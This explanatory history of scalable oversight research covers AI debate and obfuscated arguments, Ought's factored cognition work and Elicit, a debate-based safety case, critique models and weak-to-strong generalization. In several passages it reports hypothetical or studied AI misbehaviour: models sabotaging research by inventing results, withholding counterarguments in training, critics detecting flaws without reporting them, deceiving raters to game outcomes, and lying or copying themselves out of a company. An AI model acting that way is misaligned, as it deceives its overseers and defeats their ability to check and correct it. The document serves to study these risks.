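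Honest arguments in the physics debates were also long, so a judge couldn't reject every long, intricate argument without rejecting honest ones too. Barnes and Christiano drew two honest arguments as trees, which already had around 30 claims with less than half of each tree filled in. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater at the end of a branch, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask. An experienced physicist may feel that the dishonest argument approaches the problem in a messy way, but it is hard to justify this feeling to a layperson in a debate.

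In 2026 Irving told Tom Reed, a host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, that researchers first found this flaw in experiments, but his own slides from April 2019 already described a similar problem. In them, Alice says that there are no black swans, because Bob is clever and would have found one. Bob replies that his failure to find one proves little. Irving noted that the judge can't settle this without knowing how capable Bob is, and his list of possible remedies ended with "Something else?". Barnes and Christiano also credited him and others with raising the general problem years earlier. The experiments also showed that people could build such arguments about ordinary physics questions, apparently at will, and that these arguments looked much like honest ones.

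Barnes and Christiano supported this with examples but did not publish a count of how often judges fell for them. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the answer was "Not systematically". Barnes told Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast *AXRP*, that the team had come up with a number of these arguments and "eyeballed them". She wanted someone to test properly whether people can tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones. Even if people could, she would not have considered the question settled, because models trained for debate might become much better than people at constructing obfuscated arguments.

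### The damage to debate and to amplification

Before this, Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could verify any conclusion supported by a step-by-step argument humans could understand, however long the argument was. By the end of 2020 they thought it could verify only arguments that the debaters had the computing power to check, or arguments robust enough to survive a few errors. In the complexity analogy, this reduces debate from NEXP to MA, a class in which a single prover supplies a written proof and a judge with limited time checks it using random numbers. Much of the reason for having a debate then disappears, because both sides could write out their whole argument and a model that had learned to imitate a human checker could read every line.

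One reader suggested something similar, with the debaters writing full arguments in advance and quoting weak passages from each other's. The reply was that this works, and is close to how developers would probably run debates in practice, but only if the argument is short enough to write down. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions depend on arguments too long for this. An expert may be right to be 90% confident in a judgment based on years of examples, yet be unable to justify it to a layperson one logical step at a time.

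Iterated amplification had the same weakness. Its counterpart to an obfuscated argument is a decomposition that includes subquestions the model can't answer. A tree of such subquestions that gives a wrong answer can look just like a good tree that gives a right one, unless someone expands the whole tree. This argument appeared in a brief reply to a reader's question, with a promise of a fuller post. Another reader later couldn't find the post and asked whether this problem was why interest in amplification had declined.

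Debate had in any case been partly a stand-in. Barnes told Filan that she and Christiano mostly did not expect to train AI systems by debate, and that what developers eventually used would look more like amplification. Debate was easier to test with people. A tree of 30 subquestions needs 30 people who don't know the whole problem, a difficulty Ought knew well, while a debate needs two debaters and a judge. She believed the two methods had basically the same limits, so a failure of one counted against the other. (Irving, she said, took debate more seriously as a method in its own right.)

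Christiano's proposed supplement was imitative generalization, which was meant to deal with knowledge that comes from experience. Barnes gave the example of a neural network learning to identify dog breeds. If every husky in the training photographs stands on snow, the network may learn to recognise snow instead. Imitative generalization searches for a written guide that helps people label the training photographs correctly and that they find plausible in advance. People would find "a grey, fluffy, wolf-like dog" a more plausible description of a husky than "a picture with snow in it". They then use the guide to label new photographs, and a model learns from their labels. Nobody knew how to write such a guide for everything a large model has learned, and Barnes said they did not yet have an approach that looked as if it would work.

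### Who left, and why the work stopped

Irving left OpenAI first. He was one of the four main researchers on the experiments of late 2019, but by December 2020 Barnes and Christiano thanked him only for feedback and conversations. His departure alone did not end the debate work, but it left Christiano managing the alignment team. Christiano wrote in *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session in the spring of 2021, that he would probably have moved on earlier otherwise. He left at the end of January 2021, less than six weeks after the *Debate update*.

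His main reason for leaving was that he wanted to work on conceptual and theoretical questions, and he didn't think OpenAI was the best place to do that. Many of the colleagues he talked to had also left. Their departures had shaken up the safety teams, and it felt like a good time to change his own team's management, though he allowed that this might be a rationalization. He did not mention debate among his reasons, but his move to theory fits its results. The *Debate update* had concluded that the remaining problem called for theory or machine learning experiments more than for further debates between people.

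Barnes stayed at OpenAI, but when her interview with Filan came out in April 2021, she was no longer working on debate. She said the team had become "sufficiently convinced that this is a limitation" and had moved on. She was doing what she called miscellaneous safety strategy, with a few small experiments related to imitative generalization.

Her account is the best evidence that the negative result stopped the experiments. She gave it within months of the result, had no departure of her own to justify, and was frank about how thin the evidence was. The team had also said in advance that a negative result would ideally be a "crisp problem" showing why debate could not work, at least for some classes of questions. The obfuscated argument problem comes close to that.

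The departures probably explain why OpenAI stopped its debate research so completely. Barnes said there was plenty left to test, and other teams later returned to the problem. But Irving, who originated debate, and Christiano, who originated amplification, had both left. Jan Leike now ran the alignment team. Christiano had built that team to apply the best available methods to the company's most advanced models, which didn't require debate. Neither Christiano nor Barnes cited money or changed timelines, or explained why Irving left. They also didn't say whether anyone at OpenAI decided to close the project or people simply stopped working on it.

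Christiano and Barnes both moved away from debate. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit where he at first worked alone on theory. MATS's profile *Paul Christiano* lists him as ARC's executive director and as a technical advisor to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. Barnes later founded METR, which measures what AI models can do. METR's *Paul Christiano* traces the organization's origin to an ARC project called ARC Evals.

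Irving kept working on debate at DeepMind, where he led the Scalable Alignment team. In Filan's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022), he discussed three projects meant to bring AI debate closer. One used language models to look for flaws in language models, another had a model support its claims with citations, and the third estimated how uncertain a model should be about the quality of an answer. The physics debates had used human debaters because models couldn't yet argue, and these projects were groundwork for replacing them with models. Anthropic also took up the 2018 proposal, as the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes.

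### The UK institute's safety case

Irving later became chief scientist of the UK AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, and research on debate moved there with him. He wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that he joined partly because coordination is important and gets too few resources. He had already addressed the assumption of unlimited computing power at DeepMind, in the paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues.

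In May 2025 the institute turned to what debate would have to achieve in practice. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In theirs, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman model for its own AI research, and the danger is that the model sabotages the work, for instance by inventing results. One copy answers researchers' questions and can't run code. Another works inside an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, sends out something like a research paper, and has its data centre reset. The company trains the model by debate and would have to defend four claims:

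1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game well, so that neither side could do much better with a different strategy.
2. When both sides play that well, the model gives wrong answers in at most a small, known share of cases.
3. The share stays small after training, because the company goes on judging the model's answers by debate and retraining it.
4. Errors at this rate can't add up to a disaster in this setting.

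The modest fourth claim distinguishes this case from the hopes of 2018. Buhl and colleagues restricted the case to work in which a few bad actions do little damage, and they did not try to show that the model is always honest. Even so, they did not think anyone could yet make a strong argument of this kind. They called one part of the first claim a major gap. A model might avoid trying certain good moves in training, such as a counterargument it is hiding from people, and researchers had no reliable way to rule this out.

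The second claim depends on solving the obfuscated argument problem, for which they relied on prover-estimator debate. In this protocol, then unpublished, one side breaks its answer into subclaims and the other assigns them probabilities. The protocol requires that small changes in those probabilities don't alter the final answer, and they had no evidence yet that this holds for real questions. It also lacks cross-examination, so a debater might again use one word in two senses, as with the iceberg. Knowledge from experience is still a problem too, because a good researcher's sense of which project is promising may be impossible to defend step by step.

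Irving has since left government and co-founded Resolution, a research organisation that works on aligning superintelligent systems. In his 2026 interview with Reed, he still described obfuscated arguments as a problem without a good solution. He said the problem is hard to study directly with current models because their debates break down after a few turns.

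## Ought's move from experiments to the Elicit product, 2020–2023

Ought ended its experiments about a year before Barnes and Christiano ended their debate experiments, but it could not point to a problem like the one that had stopped theirs. Its leaders stayed and built Elicit instead of turning to theory. Elicit began in 2020 as a forecasting tool and became an assistant for finding and reading scientific papers. In September 2023 it became an independent company, and most of Ought's staff moved there.

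### From film reviews to forecasts

The film-review experiment that Ought published in January 2020 was its last on factored evaluation. Ought later wrote that it had finished this work at the end of 2019, but it did not announce this at the time. In a February 2020 announcement, Ought still described its work as taking place "in small-scale settings, mostly with human experts". It also called itself an "unusual research-product hybrid organization" and listed everyday questions it wanted to help with, such as how a company should plan its hiring and whether eating a lot of bread is really so bad.

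Ought introduced Elicit in November 2020. *Judgmental forecasting today* presented it as a tool for forecasts that rely on human judgment because there is too little data for a statistical model. Someone forecasting the value of SpaceX in 2030 could break the question into parts, add notes, and assign probabilities to a few ranges of values. Elicit drew the resulting curve and showed what other beliefs it implied, so the user could correct the numbers. People still did nearly all the thinking. Ought planned to have language models take over gradually, first by suggesting factors to consider and eventually by proposing entire breakdowns of a question. The user would then mainly check the models' reasoning, one part at a time.

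Forecasting suited an organization still interested in oversight because a developer can't wait until 2050 to grade a model's forecasts for that year and has to judge its reasoning instead. Ought called the project "a proving ground for aligned delegation of thinking more generally" and expected machines to exceed people at such forecasts only with the help of "yet unproven approaches such as factored cognition, factored evaluation, or debate". Almost a year after its last experiment, Ought still regarded factored cognition as an open question that it said it would have to answer for its product.

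A small competition from the forecasting period was close to an oversight experiment. Rohin Shah, who later co-wrote Google DeepMind's approach to safety, had forecast when a majority of researchers on advanced AI would agree with certain safety concerns. Entrants tried to predict what he would forecast after more thought, and they could post comments to change his mind. Iterated amplification similarly trains a model to learn what a person would conclude with more help. Stuhlmüller reported that Shah raised his probability that a majority already agreed from 0.1% to 3%, and that it would agree only after 2100 or never from 35% to 40%.

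### From forecasts to scientific papers

Ought's second change of direction was smaller and had a clearer cause. While working on forecasts, Ought found that the hardest part of many was the research and reasoning behind the numbers, which better forecasting software could not supply. It decided to work on the research instead, and stopped developing Ergo, its software library for combining statistical models with human forecasts.

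By then Ought had access to GPT-3, the much stronger successor to the model that had done badly in its 2019 tests. In 2021 Jungwon Byun, Ought's chief operating officer, who posts online as jungofthewon, described what GPT-3 might do for systematic reviews, the formal surveys of evidence common in medicine. Two people usually screen 1,000 to 10,000 publications by title and abstract, then read about 50 in full. Byun wanted GPT-3 to do as well as two experts who had read whole papers, and thought this looked like a sandwiching task.

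*The Plan for Elicit* (April 2022) describes what Ought had built in about seven months. Elicit chained together around ten subtasks. When a researcher asked a question, it searched for relevant papers and used a language model to write a one-sentence answer from each abstract. At first these sentences were often irrelevant, and some made claims that weren't in the abstract. Ought considered GPT-3 "capable but unaligned" in this case, because it was given the whole abstract and could have copied the best sentence. Training it on good examples made the answers more relevant but initially led to more fabrication. Better examples then brought misrepresentations down to about 10%, which Stuhlmüller called "obviously still unacceptable".

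Researchers liked the tool anyway. About 1,500 people a month were using it in April 2022, and 45% of survey respondents said they would be very disappointed if it went away (technology companies aim for 40%). Ought put monthly users at about 10,000 that August, when it had ten staff. By the time of the spin-off, Elicit reported more than 200,000.

### The reasons Ought gave in 2022

Ought gave its fullest explanation in August 2022, more than two and a half years after the experiments had ended, in a public Q&A session it was using to recruit people to work on Elicit. Ought was answering a question about why its approach was better than "working straight on alignment", not why it had stopped the experiments, so the answer is mostly a defence of building a product.

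It does include one criticism of the experiments. Ought had been unsure whether to test factored cognition on essays, SAT questions, film reviews or forecasts, and choosing the task felt about as hard as choosing the mechanism. When an experiment failed, Ought could not easily tell whether a simpler task would have worked or the mechanism itself was at fault. The findings "seemed brittle and highly dependent on assumptions about the task", and Ought doubted they would hold for any system people really used. Building a product helps because users bring their own tasks.

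The older record supports this account. While the experiments were running, Stuhlmüller wrote that they were "changing a lot from week to week", and that scaling up any version so far would have been a mistake. He thought it was easy to do busywork that didn't help answer the real question. The accuracy figures from the film reviews also depended heavily on settings that Ought chose after seeing the data. But at the time Stuhlmüller took the constant changes as a reason to keep refining the set-up. Ought later published a detailed list of what a better experiment would need, and several items, such as fixing the thresholds in advance, would have made the findings more robust. The results therefore gave Ought a reason to look for something better but did not force it to stop.

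Ought also said that a product gave it better feedback, and that "as a team we just like building things". The second reason is believable because it is unflattering to a research organisation. It also fits what Ought told Open Philanthropy, its main funder, before the experiments began. Open Philanthropy wrote in its account of the 2018 grant that Ought expected to move towards a more "application-driven approach" over time, "depending on research outcomes". Ought made the move even though those outcomes were inconclusive.

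Short timelines are the weakest of the stated reasons. Ought argued that some groups should develop theory and practice together instead of finishing the theory first, "especially in a world with short AI timelines", but it did not say that timelines were short. Four months earlier, Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) had said that the transition to an economy run by AI could take "two decades, or five". In its February 2020 funding announcement, Ought praised donors for considering where society would be decades from now, and it did not cite urgency as a reason in its forecasting plan that November either.

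Stuhlmüller had previously cited improved language models as a further reason. He called Elicit "the natural continuation" of the work with human participants, because Ought could now study decomposition with models. This helps explain why Ought never went back to recruiting people to read film reviews, but it can't explain why the experiments ended, because OpenAI didn't release GPT-3 until mid-2020.

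Staff departures explain little of Ought's move to Elicit, because the people who had chosen the experiments also chose the product. Stuhlmüller and Byun ran Ought throughout, and Christiano and Owain Evans stayed on its board. Ought did lose William Saunders, an experienced experimenter who had left by the time he built the interface for OpenAI's debates in 2020, and a small team would have felt his absence.

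### Whether Ought was short of money

A shortage of money is an unlikely explanation for the first change. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* (2020) dates one grant to November 2019 and the next to January 2020, just as the experiments were ending, and describes Ought's work as research on factored cognition. The two grants total $2,593,333, the first item on the donor list Ought published in February 2020. Christiano gave $900,000, the investor Jaan Tallinn $150,000, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $100,000. Smaller gifts brought the total to about $3.8 million.

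The tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Ought Inc* show how large these gifts were relative to Ought's finances. The table's last column divides net assets by that year's expenses to show roughly how long Ought could have continued without new income.

| Year to the end of February | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets | Years of spending in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $0.81 million | $0.55 million | $0.29 million | 0.5 |
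| 2020 | $4.75 million | $1.18 million | $3.84 million | 3.2 |
| 2021 | $1.78 million | $1.17 million | $4.43 million | 3.8 |
| 2022 | $0.80 million | $1.56 million | $3.77 million | 2.4 |
| 2023 | $5.06 million | $3.12 million | $5.71 million | 1.8 |
| 2024 | $2.16 million | $2.41 million | $1.96 million | 0.8 |

When Ought turned from experiments to forecasting, it had enough in reserve to cover more than three years of spending. Its main donor, Open Philanthropy, was not asking for a product either. In 2018 it had said that it would lean strongly towards renewing its support if Ought's research progress looked impressive, and that other measures of success mattered less at that stage, which if anything gave Ought a reason to keep experimenting. But both later grants were for general support, so Ought could spend them on software, and having money probably made the change easier.

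### Supervising process instead of outcomes

Ought believed it was still doing oversight research. In April 2022 it began to describe Elicit as a test of process supervision, which means judging an AI system by the steps it takes instead of by its results. Ought's *The spectrum* compares process supervision to the engineering of the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers expected the telescope to work before anyone had launched one like it, because they understood each part and how the parts fitted together. A developer who supervises outcomes adjusts the whole system until its results score well, without relying on this kind of understanding.

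In the question session, Ought described how to use language models to find out whether a study was double-blind, meaning that neither the participants nor the researchers knew who was getting the real treatment. A developer could split the question into whether the participants were blinded and whether the researchers were, rather than train one large model to read the study and answer yes or no. The question about participants splits further into whether there was a placebo and whether the participants knew if they were getting it. To find out about the placebo, one step picks out the paragraphs that might mention it. The second step reads a single paragraph, decides whether it says there was a placebo, and returns a confidence level and the relevant phrases. A person can check the second step in seconds. This is factored cognition with language models in place of Ought's human participants.

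Ought saw two advantages in supervising a system's process rather than its outcomes. First, tasks such as planning over several decades have no outcome data, so a developer can only supervise the process. Second, where outcome data exist, a capable system may learn to game them, for instance by deceiving the people who rate its work. The system has less opportunity to do this if each component has a small job that people understand and nobody tunes all the components together to raise one final score.

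One participant in the session objected that the small components might be misaligned. Ought replied that smaller models have less capacity to hide a scheme, and that a narrow task makes it easier to collect good feedback and test for failures. Ought didn't expect to avoid end-to-end training (tuning a whole system on its final results) altogether, but thought reducing it would still help.

Competition was a more serious difficulty. If a developer breaks a task into sensible steps and then tunes the whole system on an overall measure, the system will almost always improve on that measure, but its components will gradually lose their original meaning. Ought acknowledged that the history of machine learning was one of "outcomes winning". In computer vision and language processing, end-to-end systems had replaced more structured ones, which now performed much worse. Ought hoped that process-based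 systems would be good enough to switch to by the time AI became dangerous. This gave it a research reason to build a product, because only a tool that people chose to use could show that the approach was competitive.

Ought still did some research in late 2022. It released the Interactive Composition Explorer, a free tool that records each step of a decomposed task so that a developer can find the step that went wrong. It also considered saving the inputs and outputs of slow, expensive decompositions and training a model on thousands of them, as in iterated amplification. But Ought described a constant tension between research and adding features that would please users. It wouldn't make enough progress on process-based systems if it focused too much on those features, but too much focus on research might only prove that such systems were "theoretically interesting rather than actually useful".

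The claim that Elicit continued Ought's earlier experiments is fair for the method but weaker for the research question. The 2019 experiments tested whether judges who saw only part of a text could catch an expert trying to mislead them. Elicit has no such expert, and a user who doubts an answer can usually open the paper and read it. Ought also checked its results less strictly. It collected user ratings, paid contractors to evaluate answers, and used Elicit for its own research, but by August 2022 it had not yet run a controlled trial. Growth from 1,500 to 200,000 users shows that people find the tool useful, but it provides very little evidence about whether people could use decomposition to supervise a system that knows far more than they do.

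### John Wentworth's objection

A few days before the question session, the alignment researcher John Wentworth published a criticism of what he called problem factorization, the assumption that people or human-like models can split hard problems into manageable pieces. He described the post as a deliberately uncharitable rant, harsher than his considered view. He mainly argued that nobody needed an experiment to test this assumption, because companies test it every day. In his view, bureaucracies work badly even though most people in them are decent and want to help, because good coordination is scarce and it is hard to define one person's piece of the work so that it fits everyone else's.

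Wentworth thought Ought's relay experiment had turned out as anyone with office experience would predict. A participant had told him that players repeated each other's work and that the notes were mostly useless, until somebody ignored them and solved the whole puzzle in a single turn. He expected sandwiching experiments to disappoint for similar reasons. For example, he expected a business owner with legal training to write a better contract than an owner who knows no law working with a lawyer who doesn't know the business. He also recalled asking Christiano in 2019 what he would do when Ought's experiments failed. By Wentworth's account, Christiano said he would go back to more foundational research, which he did in 2021.

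In the most substantial reply, Rohin Shah argued that a company has to teach its procedures to every employee, but if every worker is a copy of the same model, developers have to work out a good procedure only once. The copies also don't compete with each other for promotion. Wentworth accepted the first point, but thought that if so much depended on it, researchers should prioritize testing it with people. Shah added that he had predicted the relay game's poor results before anyone played it. He had never expected ten-minute turns to be enough for such puzzles, so the results gave him little reason to change his mind about factored cognition.

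Replying for Ought as jungofthewon, Byun avoided the argument, saying that the two sides could play "an endless and uninteresting game" of finding examples for and against factorization. Byun preferred to discuss how the field should learn from results, for instance by having researchers register their predictions before an experiment. Wentworth answered that everyday examples provide far more evidence than experiments, with much less effort. He also thought that a safety method based on factorization would have to work for the large majority of hard problems, so a steady supply of counterexamples would rule it out.

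In the question session, Ought said it wanted to find out where decomposition is useful, and worried that it might "over-apply the decomposition hammer" to problems that needed something else. This claim is more modest and easier to defend than the one Wentworth was attacking, and Ought and Wentworth could both be right. Reviewing scientific literature is unusually easy to split up, because researchers worked out the steps of a systematic review long before language models existed. Elicit's success at it doesn't show that decomposition works on problems nobody yet knows how to solve.

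### The spin-off

In April 2022 a reader asked whether Ought should put less emphasis on commercial success. Ought answered that as a non-profit it had "no obligation to make a commercially successful product". In the August session, Ought said that balancing research against users' needs would probably be harder for a for-profit company. Thirteen months later Elicit was a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a legal commitment to a public purpose.

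Ought's board gave its reason for the spin-off at the time of the decision, saying it would allow Elicit "to raise funding and scale up its efforts". The board sold Ought's intellectual property to the new company after an independent valuation, and Ought received an equity stake. Three directors made the decision: Evans, Christiano and the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt. The board said that none of them had a conflict of interest in the new company. According to the filings in ProPublica's collection, Cotton-Barratt had joined the board in May 2023, and Evans replaced Stuhlmüller as Ought's chief executive that August.

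Elicit announced $9 million in seed funding, led by the venture fund Fifty Years. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was one of the individual investors. Elicit planned to spend the money on developing the product and expanding its team, and was hiring product managers and software engineers.

Ought had $5.7 million in net assets in February 2023, so it wasn't about to run out of money. But its expenses had doubled in a year, and it had lost its largest recent donor, the Future Fund, a charitable fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt in November 2022. The Future Fund had given Ought $5 million by July 2022, which probably accounts for nearly all of Ought's revenue in the year to February 2023. The board did not mention this loss, so any link to the spin-off is an inference, though losing such a donor would have made venture capital more attractive. In the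 year of the spin-off, net assets fell by about $3.75 million, but Ought spent only $0.25 million more than it took in. The summary figures do not show where the other $3.5 million went.

Commercial priorities therefore explain the second organisational change much better than the first. By 2023 Ought had a popular product with rising annual costs, and investors were willing to fund it. When Ought chose to build that product three years earlier, donors were paying for research on factored cognition and it did not need investors.

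### What remained by 2026

After the spin-off, Ought was no longer an active research program. Its board at the time expected operations to be minimal for the next few years, and said that Ought might resume its activities if Elicit returned profits to investors. The spin-off is still the latest announcement in the *Updates* list on Ought's website.

Elicit continued to publish on AI safety for a while. It described its contributions to the field in October 2023, and in January 2025 it argued that reinforcement learning could not deliver safe, long-term intelligence, continuing the case against relying on outcomes. Stuhlmüller also remained interested in oversight experiments, and in 2024 he shared results suggesting that GPT-3.5 could judge debates between copies of GPT-4o, a much stronger model. This work was closer to Ought's original question than anything in the product, though it used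 debate, which Ought had never adopted.

The company moved further into business, raising $22 million in February 2025 to expand beyond academia. That November it published a vision that opened with the question of what would happen if California tried to secede from the United States, the kind of question Elicit first set out to help with in 2020. In June 2026 Elicit described itself as "AI for scientific research", and Stuhlmüller, now its chief executive, was giving talks on how to choose targets for cancer drugs by turning the review of each target into a causal model. Byun wrote that the company had built its own programming language for reasoning "because LLMs break at scale". Elicit still uses decomposition to build reliable software, but there is little sign of a separate effort to find out how far people can supervise systems that surpass them.

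Process supervision also spread to larger laboratories. DeepMind researcher Jonathan Uesato had commented on a draft of Ought's 2022 essay. Later that year he, Irving and others compared feedback on reasoning steps with feedback on final answers, using mathematical word problems. OpenAI then ran its own comparison, and *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that a model trained to grade each step was "much more reliable" than one trained on final answers, but that nobody knew whether this would hold outside mathematics.

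## What OpenAI's alignment researchers tested before and during Superalignment, 2021–2024

After the debate experiments ended, OpenAI's alignment researchers stopped using people as stand-ins for AI systems and began training models to help people judge other models. The work on grading reasoning steps was part of this change. The researchers' results from 2022 to 2024 were mostly encouraging, but nearly all came from tasks that people could already check.

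### From debaters to trained assistants

Jan Leike joined OpenAI in early 2021. He had spent four years at DeepMind working on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and recursive reward modelling, according to Filan's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict those ratings, and developers train the first model to give answers that the reward model rates highly. In recursive reward modelling, developers first train an assistant to help with evaluation, which should be easier than the task itself. A person working with this assistant can rate answers to harder questions, and developers can use those ratings to train a better assistant.

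In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) made an early attempt at scalable oversight using whole novels. A version of GPT-3 summarised short sections, then summarised the summaries until it had covered the book. People could rate its work quickly without having read the book, and about 5% of the book summaries were as good as human ones. The method was close to Ought's factored cognition, with a model doing the small pieces. Christiano and Leike both co-wrote the paper, so the research had some continuity when its leader changed.

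By August 2022 recursive reward modelling was the team's "main direction", according to OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which still listed debate and iterated amplification as possible techniques. The choice fits the personnel explanation, since Leike had brought the method with him. But Leike could also use language models to write useful comments, which Barnes and Christiano could not do in 2019 because the models were not yet good enough. OpenAI's stated reason was that it thought building assistants was the best way to learn about AI-assisted evaluation.

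### Flaws that a model detects but does not report

William Saunders, formerly of Ought, helped train a model that writes critiques. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) gave paid raters a text, a question about one aspect of it, and a short summary that answered the question. One text was a story about a quiet king who takes the narrator on adventures, and the question asked about the setting. The summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom but failed to mention that the kingdom is in the video game Minecraft.

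The raters had to list every flaw they could find. In half of the assignments they also saw eight critiques by the model, which they could copy, edit or ignore. With this help they found about 50% more flaws. They criticised 78% of the model's summaries, up from 54% without help, and gave them an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, down from 5.6.

A rater may accept a persuasive complaint about a sound summary, so more criticism is not necessarily better. Saunders and colleagues therefore had people write misleading summaries and record the flaws they had planted. Raters found 27% of the planted flaws without help and 45% with it, which still left more than half undetected. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted critiques valid, close to the 73% for unassisted ones.

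A model may also be able to tell that an answer is bad without being able to put the problem into words. To measure this, the researchers took pairs of the model's answers and chose the better one using either the model's yes-or-no judgment of whether an answer had a flaw or its written critiques, which people checked and ranked by severity. On summaries, the yes-or-no judgment chose better, and this "discriminator-critique gap" was about as large for big models as for small ones. Among artificial tasks, the gap also appeared in logic puzzles, but critiques did better in addition and reading comprehension.

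The gap on summaries may have a harmless cause. Saunders and colleagues suggested that a model might recognise a careless author's writing style and guess that there is a flaw without finding it. But Leike told Filan that a large gap would be very worrying. With a large gap, developers could not count on a critic to report a bug planted by another copy of the same model, even if the critic could detect it.

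None of this dealt with obfuscated arguments, since a critic would probably have as much trouble finding the flaw in one as an honest debater does. Saunders and colleagues acknowledged a related difficulty, that judging a plan for climate change may require answers to hard economic questions, which may themselves depend on climate predictions. Their own task took a person about ten minutes at most. The experiment was also easier to pass than the physics debates, because it tested only whether help was better than no help.

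### The four-year plan

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a new team and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led the team. They aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, within four years. They planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", make sure it was trustworthy, and then use vast amounts of computing power to have it do most of the work.

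The team would train this system by combining scalable oversight with research on how models generalise from tasks people can supervise to tasks they can't. The team would then check the result by searching automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings. It would test these checks by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the checks caught them.

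OpenAI wrote in the same announcement that superintelligence "could arrive this decade". Leike told Filan that he had wanted an achievable goal that would still be useful if AI progressed very fast. Working backwards from mid-2027, he wanted the automated researcher to be mostly finished by mid-2026. The team should know by mid-2025 which techniques would make it trustworthy, which allowed about two years for the research and left mostly engineering after that. If models improved more slowly, the project would take longer but would also be less urgent. The team had already tried GPT-4 on alignment research and found it "just not very useful".

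The short schedule favoured methods that the team could test on existing models and improve by adding computing power. Leike described the strategy as turning compute into alignment. He thought the team of about 20 people was unlikely to exceed 100, because copies of the model would eventually do most of the work. He also considered it reasonably likely that AI would suddenly start improving much faster, and thought only automated researchers could keep up if it did. He worried less than Ought had about losing to more capable systems in the market, because an automated researcher only had to be useful inside OpenAI.

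But the belief that superintelligence might arrive by 2030 explains the urgency of the 2023 program better than its basic strategy. OpenAI had already made automated alignment research its aim in August 2022, without a deadline, and had said it didn't know when models would be capable enough. It reasoned that an alignment solution that worked for AI of any ability would probably be very hard to find, so it made more sense to build a system that could help look for one.

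Filan raised the objection that a system creative enough for alignment research, with a good understanding of how AI systems go wrong, might already be dangerous. OpenAI had itself listed this as a limitation in 2022. Leike answered that researchers could give the system small, self-contained tasks, such as reading a paper and suggesting the next experiment. He said they could also measure how well it could lie or copy itself out of the company, and compare this with its usefulness for research. He admitted that nobody could easily predict which skills would come first.

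The plan also depended on alignment research being easier to evaluate than to produce, as Leike argued on the *80,000 Hours* podcast. Disagreements within the field cast some doubt on this, and were one reason Leike distrusted sandwiching, which relies on experts to decide who was right. Sandwiching had also gone badly in preliminary experiments at OpenAI, where people who couldn't program used an assistant to look for problems in code and "didn't even know how to ask the right questions". He preferred to plant known flaws, as in the summary experiment, and count how many of them people found.

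### Weak teachers and strong students

The team's best-known experiment was about generalisation, which Leike had originally hoped not to rely on. He had planned to have people, with AI help, check a random sample of everything a model did, so that the unchecked cases would resemble the checked ones. He told Filan that Sutskever had often asked what happens when the unchecked cases differ, and that Collin Burns was leading a new group to study this. Sutskever and Burns seem to have influenced this change of direction more than any earlier result did.

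In December 2023 the group published its findings. Scalable oversight tries to improve the supervisor, but Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked how much a strong model could learn from a supervisor that stays weak. They used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system:

1. Train the small model on correct answers and have it label new examples. Its own performance is the weak score.
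2. Train the large model on those labels, including the wrong ones. Its performance is the weak-to-strong score.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its performance is the strong ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three:

PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

Suppose the teacher scores 60, the student it trains scores 75, and a student trained on correct answers scores 80. The PGR is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 15/20 = 0.75, so the student recovered three-quarters of the gap. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means the teacher's flawed labels worked as well as correct ones.

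A student could learn to copy its teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues hoped it would do better because a large model has already learned a great deal before anyone gives it labels. A model that can write complicated code, for example, probably also represents whether the code does what the user asked. The teacher only has to bring out this ability, which is easier than teaching it.

All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and initial training took about ten million times as much computing power for the largest as for the smallest. A "GPT-2-level" teacher is a small model from this family, not GPT-2 itself. The results differed greatly between the three kinds of task.

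| Task | PGR with ordinary training on weak labels | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment | Typically about 0.5 with a GPT-2-level teacher and a GPT-4 student | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, which raised PGR to nearly 0.8 |
| Chess puzzles, in which the model predicts the best move | Close to 0 with the smallest teachers, and above 0.4 in some cases where teacher and student were close in size | Training a chain of models of increasing size |
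| Reward modelling, in which the model predicts which ChatGPT reply people prefer | Usually about 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | First training the student on the text of the conversations, which added 0.1 to 0.2 |

The confidence reward encourages a student to keep its own answer when the label contradicts it. It helped most when the smallest teacher trained the largest student, raising the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. Smaller students did slightly worse with it than with ordinary training. Training in stages, where a small teacher trained a somewhat larger model that then taught a still larger one, helped in chess. It helped only a little on the language benchmarks and not at all in reward modelling.

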